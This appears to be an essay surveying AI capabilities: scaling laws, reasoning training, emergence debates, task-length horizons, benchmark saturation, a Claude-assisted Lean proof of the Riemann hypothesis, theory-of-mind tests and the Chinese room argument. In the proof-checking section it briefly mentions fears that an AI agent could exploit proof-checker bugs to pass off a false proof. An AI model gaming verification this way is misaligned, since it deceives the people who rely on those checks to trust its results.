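The formula also showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they used. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and learned from 1.4 trillion fragments. It beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which took about the same compute to train but had four times as many weights and learned from only 300 billion fragments. The formula's constants are less certain than they look. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to data they reconstructed from the original paper and got 1.82 for E and 0.37 for b.

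A forecaster would like to know which abilities a model will have when its error reaches 1.80, and the formula doesn't provide that.

### Learning from correct answers

Training on text is now only the first stage. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1, it reported that the model solved 74 per cent of the problems on that year's AIME, a contest for strong mathematics students in American high schools. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, solved 12 per cent. When o1 tried each problem 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer, o1's score rose to 83 per cent. OpenAI found that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and more time to reason. But each equal gain required multiplying the computation again, so returns diminish here too.

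The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how little instruction this kind of training needs. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it rewarded a model mainly for correct final answers and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. The model's AIME score rose from 16 to 71 per cent. During training, it also began to write longer solutions and go back over its own steps.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) doubted that reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, they compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models solved more problems when given hundreds of tries. A model with a 2 per cent chance of solving a problem on each try has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries, so in a sense it could already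 solve the problem before the training. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small models, and the finding may not hold for the largest ones. Even if it does, a model that succeeds at the first attempt is far more useful than one that succeeds once in fifty, especially when a task has many steps.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, the smaller versions of GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong, and the score jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP. If general competence emerged this way, a somewhat larger model could acquire it without warning.

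*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that apparent jumps in ability come from how tests are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if all of them are right. With 50 per cent accuracy per step, it succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time. With 80 per cent it succeeds 11 per cent of the time, and with 95 per cent it succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like total failure followed by sudden success. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums with only some digits wrong, its scores rose smoothly. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92 per cent of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer.

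Later work suggests that scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found tests on which models did no better than chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit. But some jumps can be predicted. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. They could then predict whether it would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

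The explanation by Schaeffer and colleagues is less comforting than it sounds for anyone worried about a sudden crossing. If a machine's usefulness depends on finishing whole tasks, its usefulness can change quickly while the machine improves slowly. For example, a company can't use a payroll program that gets nine out of ten steps right.

### How long a task can machines finish?

METR, a research organisation in California, measures how well AI models can finish whole tasks. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the models attempt the same ones. It then fits a curve to the results to find each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time.

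GPT-4, from March 2023, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes, GPT-5 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Since 2019 the horizon had doubled about every 196 days, a 3.6-fold increase each year. Since 2024 it had doubled every 89 days, a 17-fold increase each year.

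METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take people "at least 16 hours", and warned in May 2026 that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for it, and it has few that take people so long. If a model had an even chance at each of ten such tasks, luck alone could easily produce anything from two successes to eight. Estimates below 16 hours are also rough. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, on an older set of tasks, it gave a range from under two hours to over 20.

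Horizons are also much shorter if the machine has to be reliable. In that first measurement, Opus 4.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon was only 27 minutes. The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggested a model in which an AI system has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task. A system with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of about 5 hours and a 99 per cent horizon of 14 minutes. For Opus 4.5, the model predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 93 minutes, much longer than the 27 minutes measured. Opus 4.5 evidently failed some short tasks for reasons that had little to do with their length.

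This is a serious objection to saying that a machine can do a day's work because its horizon is a day, but a weaker one to the trend. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in May 2026 that the 80 per cent horizon had been doubling about every 4.2 months, or growing about sevenfold a year.

### Scores that reach the top

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how able each AI model is, much as an exam board might compare pupils who sat different papers. The index can therefore keep rising after individual benchmarks become too easy. GPT-4 scored 126, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. According to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, and it has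 kept close to that pace. However, the scale has no natural unit, and no score on it marks human level.

Epoch also runs FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems. Its hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level questions that can take specialists weeks. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, and Epoch declared the level saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between strong models.

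The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, designed *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) to answer his objection that practice inflates scores. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. The best AI model scored 0.5 per cent at launch, Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and Astra scored 62.7 per cent on 3 September.

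On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the software that describes the game to the model, carries out its moves and controls how much of the earlier play it can still access. This harness used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. The foundation uses the 62.7 per cent score to compare Astra with other models, because all of them can run on its standard harness. The 99.9 per cent score is the better guide to what a well-equipped system can do. The gap suggests that Astra's main difficulty was keeping track of what it had learned, which fits the weakness in lasting memory that Dehaene and Naccache saw in Claude. The foundation does not claim that either score makes Astra an AGI.

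Some benchmarks are less trustworthy than they look. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 per cent of the problems. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark's development and had access to many of the problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems. OpenAI examined 138 that models often failed and reported in February 2026 that at least 59 per cent had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 of the 500, so a faultless programmer might score less than 84 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. A score well above 84 per cent could therefore mean that a model had memorised what the tests require.

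In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new problems in the style of a popular benchmark to test how much leaks of test problems into training data had raised models' scores. Some models scored up to 8 per cent lower on the new problems, but the leading ones lost very little. Leaks had inflated some scores but did not account for most of the models' ability.

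### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Nobody had proved it before, so Claude could not have memorised a proof.

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function. For any number s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that, apart from the negative even numbers, the function is zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. This would limit how unevenly the primes can be spread. For example, a standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498, a difference of 130. The hypothesis implies that this difference can't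 exceed about 550, and it gives similar limits for larger numbers.

For months, AI systems had been getting closer to proving the Riemann hypothesis. In August, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*, a Claude model raised the best proven lower bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Anthropic did not expect the technique to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. In October OpenAI published a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker statement that the real parts of the zeros are all below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts soon made sense of that proof.

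Alpöge's proof was much harder to read. He posted a four-page note on his website with about 17 million lines of code in 175,187 files. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so exactly that a small program, called the kernel, can check every step. He released no version written for mathematicians. In the note he mentioned a written draft of more than 250,000 pages, but three days later he said this was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

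### What the checks established

A check in Lean confirms only the theorem stated in the code, which may not be the one people think it is. Eight days before the announcement, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Xena, illustrated this with a two-line version of Fermat's last theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is 3 or more. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample. The problem also arises in practice. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers in October, 290 of them with Lean code, and for about 38 of those the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

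On 21 November, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that Alpöge's proof is correct. It passed four tests:

- Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
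- Several proof checkers, some of them by outside developers and in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms and no extra assumptions. One checker took 28 minutes to go through the whole proof on a powerful computer, and another took just over three.

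Lean's kernel checks proofs by applying fixed rules of logic and isn't an AI model, so using it to check another program's work isn't circular. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to recur in a version written in another language. Still, *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how researchers using AI models found several bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and how some people feared that an AI agent would exploit one to pass off a false proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to, but he wrote a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof. Con-leche accepted the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which leaves hardly any room for doubt unless set theory, on which con-leche's own proof depends, is inconsistent.

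The joint certificate covers only the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge also claimed a proof of a generalised version for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Sutherland's checks and those in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, covered that theorem too, and neither mathematician found an error. Both used Claude, but they published their files so that anyone could repeat the checks. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce and release a version of the proof of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein confirmed the next day that it proves the same theorems.

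### Who found the proof, and who understands it?

It is much less certain how Alpöge and Claude arrived at the proof, because the evidence is mainly Alpöge's own note. He writes that he built on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, who proved a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says he replaced it with a long chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude proposed how long to make the chain. He writes that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end.

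According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of the proof's central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but limited in size. These two properties conflict, just as a positive whole number divisible by a million must be at least a million, and the conflict leads to the estimates that the proof needs.

Alpöge admits that his description of Claude's part, which he took from a machine-written summary, might make no sense. Experts quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* could not follow his outline, and one said that only the Lean code made the claim worth taking seriously. According to the same article, this result seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model, unlike other recent AI results. In a New York Times report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz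 also thought so and compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

Nobody outside Anthropic can yet check that judgement. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere* says it was unclear how much computing power the work took. Anthropic also went public in the week of the announcement, although Alpöge denies any cynical motive for the timing. None of this affects whether the proof is correct, but it matters for judging how much of the work a machine could have done without him.

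By early December no human fully understood the proof, according to Fields Medal winner James Maynard, quoted in International Business Times. Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. It deduces the hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a short derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which also leaves a key bound unproved. Root.cz describes two attempts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, to reconstruct the proof in ordinary mathematical language, but AI systems did much of the work and no independent mathematician had reviewed either in full. The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by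 mathematicians.

People may eventually complete a proof without AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete draft of about 900 pages, written without AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, considered it credible, but Masullo said it was not ready to submit. Conrad also said that releasing a proof one doesn't fully understand is "completely outrageous".

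### Beyond mathematics

Few people had expected the result so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof is hard to reconcile with Landgrebe and Smith's view that machines can't cope with anything absent from their training material. It probably needed an expert's guidance, but the expert didn't know the answer and the training material didn't contain it.

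How much an AI's skill in mathematics implies about its general competence depends on how well that skill carries over to other work. Mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a program can check every attempt and training can reward the ones that pass. The newsletter *Understanding AI* raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, in the newsletter thezvi, Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which would include improving AI.

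These two views are compatible, because much of what people do is hard to test. A program can check a proof in minutes, but a company may wait ten years to learn whether it built a factory in the right place, and even then it won't know how the other sites would have turned out. Developers can't give a machine millions of practice attempts at a decision like that unless they can simulate the consequences, and the simulation may be wrong in ways that change which choice looks best.

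## Can machines work out what other people believe?

Much of the work that is hard to test involves other people. A negotiator has to judge what the other side knows, and a teacher has to notice what a pupil has misunderstood. Both rely on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to other people and use these to predict what they will do. A machine without this ability would fall short of general competence.

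### The false-belief test

The term "theory of mind" comes from a 1978 paper by David Premack and Guy Woodruff, who wanted to know whether chimpanzees can work out what others think. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah films of a man with a problem, such as bananas out of his reach, and she usually picked the photograph that showed the solution. But Sarah could have picked whatever would get the bananas, without considering what the man thought. When people's beliefs are true, an observer can often predict their behaviour from the facts alone, so a convincing test needs someone whose belief is false.

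Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published such a test for children in 1983. In their story, a boy called Maxi puts some chocolate in a cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to a different cupboard. The child then has to say where Maxi will look when he comes back. To answer correctly, the child has to realise that Maxi didn't see the move and still believes the chocolate is in the old cupboard. A child who considers only where the chocolate really is points to the new one. None of the three-year-olds got two such stories right, compared with 57 per cent of children aged four to six and 86 per cent of those aged six to nine.

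Psychologists regard passing the test as a milestone because it shows that a child understands that minds represent the world and can get it wrong. Children who understand this can also begin to make sense of lies, bluffs and misunderstandings.

### Language models take the test

*Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* (Kosinski, 2023) tested language models on 40 false-belief tasks. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and can't see inside. GPT-3.5 gave a 99 per cent probability that she believes it is full of chocolate, and it solved about 90 per cent of the tasks. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text. Stories are full of people who believe different things, so a model that tracks their beliefs will predict the next word better.

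*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 with small changes that should have reversed the answers. In one version the bag was transparent, and in another Sam had filled it and written the label herself. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would believe it held chocolate. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a probability of 99 per cent. Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score. A program that gets 100 easy multiplications right and fails completely at 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers instead of learning to multiply.

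Kosinski replied that Ullman had altered only two of the 40 tasks, and that a model might fail with a transparent bag because it doesn't understand transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, found some support for this. Models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. But working out what people know from what they can see is part of theory of mind, so the explanation only partly excuses the failure.

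Kosinski also made his test much stricter in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, the revised study, published in *PNAS* in 2024. He added three controls to each false-belief story in which the person's belief is true, for instance because Sam looks inside the bag first. He then wrote a reversed version of each of the four stories, with chocolate in the bag and "popcorn" on the label. A model answered two questions about each of the eight stories, one about the facts and one about the person's belief, and got credit only if all 16 answers were right. Someone who guessed between two answers each time would succeed on average once in 65,536 attempts.

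GPT-3.5's score fell to 60 per cent when Kosinski revised the stories and to 20 per cent when he added the controls. It had evidently passed many of the original tasks by treating the person in the story as wrong by default. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent under the strict rules, about the same as six-year-olds in an analysis of 178 earlier studies. Those studies mostly scored children less strictly, so the comparison probably understates how well GPT-4 did.

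### How do models compare with adults?

*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 with 1,907 people. The researchers used five kinds of test and wrote new questions for those already published, in case the models had seen the originals in training. Nearly everyone passed the false-belief stories, and so did all three models. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints and explaining why characters lie or bluff.

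GPT-4 did worse at recognising a faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa calls them horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful, but when the researchers asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it usually answered that the story didn't provide enough information. When they asked instead whether Lisa was more likely to have known or not, it answered correctly for every story. GPT-4 could make the inference, but its answers to the original question were too cautious.

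Llama 2 had the opposite problem. It scored almost perfectly on the original faux pas stories, but the correct answer there was always that the speaker didn't know. When Strachan and colleagues wrote versions that implied the speaker did know, Llama 2 answered much as it did when there was no clue either way. Test scores can therefore overstate or understate a model's ability.

### Which failures have gone?

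By 2026 the standard tests had become too easy. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-3-mini. All passed every basic false-belief story, and only Grok-3-mini made a mistake on questions about what one character thinks another believes. GPT-5 correctly explained every story involving sarcasm, white lies or double bluffs. In 2023, most models had scored below children aged seven to ten on tests of this kind.

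De Haan and colleagues also took seven of Ullman's eight changes and wrote two new stories for each. The table compares the results with GPT-3.5's answers to Ullman's own stories.

| Change to the story | GPT-3.5's probability for the wrong answer, 2023 | Claude's score on new stories, 2026 | GPT-5's score on new stories, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The container with the false label is transparent | 95% | 100% | 100% |
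| The person can't use the label | 98% | 100% | 50% |
| A friend has told the person what is inside | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| The person filled the container and wrote the label | 87% | 100% | 75% |
| Someone moves an object between transparent containers | 94% | 0% | 50% |
| The object is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Someone tells the person about the move | 97% | 100% | 100% |

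Most of the failures have gone, but two remain. In one story, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. When Adu comes back, he should be able to see the flower straight away, but Claude predicted that he would look for it on the chest. In its reasoning, Claude called the story "a classic false belief task". De Haan and colleagues think the models fail because the answer is obvious only to someone who can picture the room. Claude may instead have recognised a familiar plot and given the familiar answer.

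Neither explanation proves that Claude lacks theory of mind. Strachan and colleagues tested 757 people on Ullman's changes, and people also failed on half of the changes. The scores in the table are rough because each comes from only two stories. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

Claude averaged 71 per cent on the altered stories when it could reason before answering and 50 per cent when it couldn't. But *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models often did no better than ordinary ones on theory-of-mind tests, and that more reasoning made some OpenAI models worse. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on one benchmark when the researchers removed the multiple-choice options, which suggests that it had been using the options as a guide.

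Results from 2025, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce, show how more reasoning can produce a misleading improvement. On rewritten stories of the Maxi type, OpenAI's o3-mini got 62.5 per cent of the false-belief questions right with little reasoning and 99.5 per cent with a lot. But its score on true-belief questions fell from 65.5 to 28.5 per cent, so its average across the two types stayed at 64 per cent. It had mainly become more likely to answer that people are mistaken. The larger model o1, by contrast, improved on true-belief questions with more reasoning, from 37 to 49 per cent.

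### Stating a belief and acting on it

In everyday life, people rarely have to answer a question about what someone believes. They have to take the belief into account while doing something else. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked three questions:

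- Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
- Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
- If she paid, was that reasonable?

A model that correctly answers that Mary is unaware of the mould should be able to answer the other two questions easily. The leading models, including GPT-5, were right about what people in the stories knew more than 95 per cent of the time. But most of them, GPT-5 included, scored at least 30 per cent lower when predicting behaviour. The best result was o1-preview's 84 per cent. Smaller models did worse than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Claude 3 Haiku was right 24 per cent of the time when predicting behaviour and 17 per cent when judging it, so it must have been answering as if people like Mary knew about the mould.

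When Gu and colleagues reminded GPT-4o of its own answer about what the person knew and told it to reason about that first, the share of its predictions that were right rose from about half to over 90 per cent. The model already had the information but didn't use it without help.

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) argues that most tests of theory of mind miss this problem. It distinguishes literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. In people, researchers can usually infer functional theory of mind from literal, because someone who expects an opponent to play rock will normally play paper. They can't assume that a language model will do the same.

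To test this, Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. They measured regret, which is the best possible score minus the actual score, averaged over the rounds. A player who chooses at random scores 0 on average, so their regret is 1.

The largest version of Llama 2 correctly predicted the opponent's move 97 per cent of the time, but its regret was 0.97, almost as bad as random play. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been about 0.05. Mixtral, the best language model in the experiment, had a regret of 0.54, while a simple program that learned from the results of its moves had a regret of 0.08.

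These were open models from 2023, and the result may not hold for current ones. Predicting an opponent that never changes its move takes no insight into beliefs. The experiment is better evidence that a model can fail to use information it has than that it can't infer beliefs. SimpleToM shows that a milder version of the same problem persisted in GPT-5.

### Can researchers find beliefs inside a model?

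A model that tracks beliefs should contain some record of them. *Re-evaluating theory of mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) mentions work that looked for information about true and false beliefs inside models, using stories written for experiments that recorded single neurons in people. In 2024, Wentao Zhu and colleagues could tell from a model's internal activity whether a character's belief was true. When they altered that activity, the model's performance on questions about beliefs changed sharply, so the model was evidently using the information.

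In 2025 Nikhil Prakash and colleagues traced the process in more detail in a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model gives each character, container and drink an internal tag based on its order in the story. When asked what Bob believes is in the bottle, the model uses the tags for Bob and the bottle to find the matching drink. If Bob can see Carla, another tag links them, and the model uses it to add what Carla did to what Bob knows. When the researchers swapped tags between stories, the answers changed as this account predicts.

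This is hard to explain as a simple association between words. But the stories were short and followed a fixed pattern, and the model may work differently on messier ones. A similar system of tags could track who owns which car, so this may be a general method for tracking information that also works for beliefs.

### What explains the successes?

Models may do well on these tests because the tests were in their training data. The story of Maxi has been in print since 1983, and many versions are online. If this were the whole explanation, scores should fall sharply on new stories, but Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 did about as well on new stories as on published ones.

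Another explanation is that models use shortcuts, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from his questioner. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ToMBench*, describe this as a common interpretation of the failures on altered stories. A shortcut should work on a familiar plot and fail when a small change reverses the answer. This pattern fits the results for GPT-3.5, Llama 2 on the faux pas stories, and probably o3-mini. It fits the newest models less well, since they pass most of the altered versions that GPT-3.5 failed.

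If models have a general ability instead, it should carry over to unfamiliar kinds of task. Kosinski found that models' scores on his two types of story correlated at 0.98, and took this as a sign of a single underlying ability. But his 11 models ranged from tiny to very large, and scores on almost any two language tasks would rise together across such a range.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, testing nine leading models that can process pictures. In the Director Task, someone behind a set of shelves asks for an object but can't see everything on the shelves. If he asks for the smallest cup, the right choice is the smallest one he can see. When the models answered without reasoning first, they ignored his point of view on 78 per cent of trials, as children tend to. Reasoning first helped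 several of the models.

The other test used animations of triangles that move as if, for example, one were tricking the other. The models attributed too little intention to the triangles. They did about as well as typical adults with random and simple goal-directed movements, so poor image processing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. No single model was the closest to typical adults on both tests.

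The best explanation of the evidence is that current models can work out beliefs in new stories, which memory alone can't explain, but not reliably in every setting. To show a general ability, a single model would have to pass true-belief controls, unfamiliar formats and tests of action, all without reminders. *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (Pang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) recommends building a case from several kinds of evidence in this way, as researchers do with animals.

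This leaves a gap in general competence. An assistant that can state what a customer has misunderstood, but then gives advice as if the customer had understood it, is not yet a substitute for a good adviser. However, a reminder fixed most of GPT-4o's mistakes, so further training may well fix them too.

Passing would be much weaker evidence about the understanding threshold. A child finds the test hard partly because she knows where the chocolate is and has to set that knowledge aside. Strachan and colleagues suggest that a language model may have no point of view of its own to set aside, so the same answer could be easier for it. Ullman adds that we can accept the test as a good measure for children and still doubt a machine that passes, because we should also consider how it arrives at its answers. De Haan and colleagues, like Chalmers, judge by behaviour alone, so their tests can't show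 whether a machine experiences anything or grasps what a belief is.

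## Do machines understand what they say?

A machine would have to cross Rota's "barrier of meaning" to grasp what a belief is. Thirty researchers from fields as different as robotics and animal behaviour discussed whether any machine could cross it at the Santa Fe Institute's workshop in 2018.

The participants could not define understanding. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and one of the organisers, reported that they instead listed its usual signs, such as knowing how objects behave and adapting an idea to unfamiliar surroundings. One participant proposed a test using the word "jump". A machine that understood the word would jump when asked, recognise when others were jumping, act out a jump with two fingers, and avoid hitting the ceiling.

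### Does a lack of understanding make machines fail?

The AI systems of 2018 were brittle, meaning they could fail on inputs only slightly different from those in their training. For example, the Santa Fe Institute described glasses, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, that made face-recognition systems misidentify the wearer. Mitchell tentatively attributed such failures, among other limits, to a lack of understanding.

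High test scores were weak evidence against her view. Programs had quickly overtaken people on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, but they remained poor at answering questions in general. One participant blamed "cheap tricks", meaning that programs exploit regularities in the test data. Researchers had designed the Winograd schemas to rule out such tricks, but even these turned out to allow some. A typical schema says that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and asks what is too big.

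The abilities of later systems are much harder to dismiss. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of most of the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3, and Claude helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody yet fully understands. Either these systems have acquired some of the understanding that Mitchell thought was missing, or competence requires less understanding than she suspected.

Very capable programs can still be brittle. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person. Their program played badly by normal standards, but it beat KataGo in more than 97 per cent of games. Its best trick was to surround a large ring of KataGo's stones, because KataGo failed to detect that the ring was in danger. A strong amateur learned the trick and won with it too. KataGo evidently lacked something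 that even a modest human player has, yet it could still beat every professional. Mitchell's suggestion may therefore explain why machines fail in odd situations without implying a limit on what they can do elsewhere.

### The Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) makes the best-known argument that no program can cross the barrier. Searle was responding to researchers who claimed that a program by Roger Schank at Yale literally understood the stories it answered questions about. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that the man did not eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't mention this, because Schank had given it general information about restaurants.

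Searle imagined himself alone in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to pass out in response to the ones that come in, and he identifies all of them by shape. Without his knowing it, the symbols that come in are stories and questions, and the ones he passes out are correct answers. The argument runs as follows:

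1. A computer program works on symbols by their shape alone.
2. A person could carry out any such program by hand without understanding the symbols.
3. In running the program, a computer has nothing that this person lacks.
4. So running a program is never enough for understanding.

Searle had already tried the argument on AI researchers, and he named their replies after the universities where he heard them. According to the systems reply, from Berkeley, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only part of a larger system, including the rule book and scratch paper, that does. Searle answered that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

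This answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no system within the person can understand it either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher David Cole attacked that kind of assumption in 1984 by imagining that each of his neurons was conscious. The neurons might find it absurd that they understood English together when none of them did alone, but they would be wrong. A whole and its parts can differ in what they understand.

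The room is also hard to picture at the scale of a real language model. A model with 100 billion weights does about 200 billion operations for each word fragment it produces. If the man in the room did one operation a second, he would need more than 6,000 years to produce a fragment and over a million years to write a paragraph. Our intuition that there is no understanding in the room comes from picturing a man with a book, and it may not be reliable for a process on that scale. But doubting the intuition doesn't show that the system understands. Searle was right that his opponents had little reason to credit it with understanding except its good answers, and whether good answers are enough was the point in dispute.

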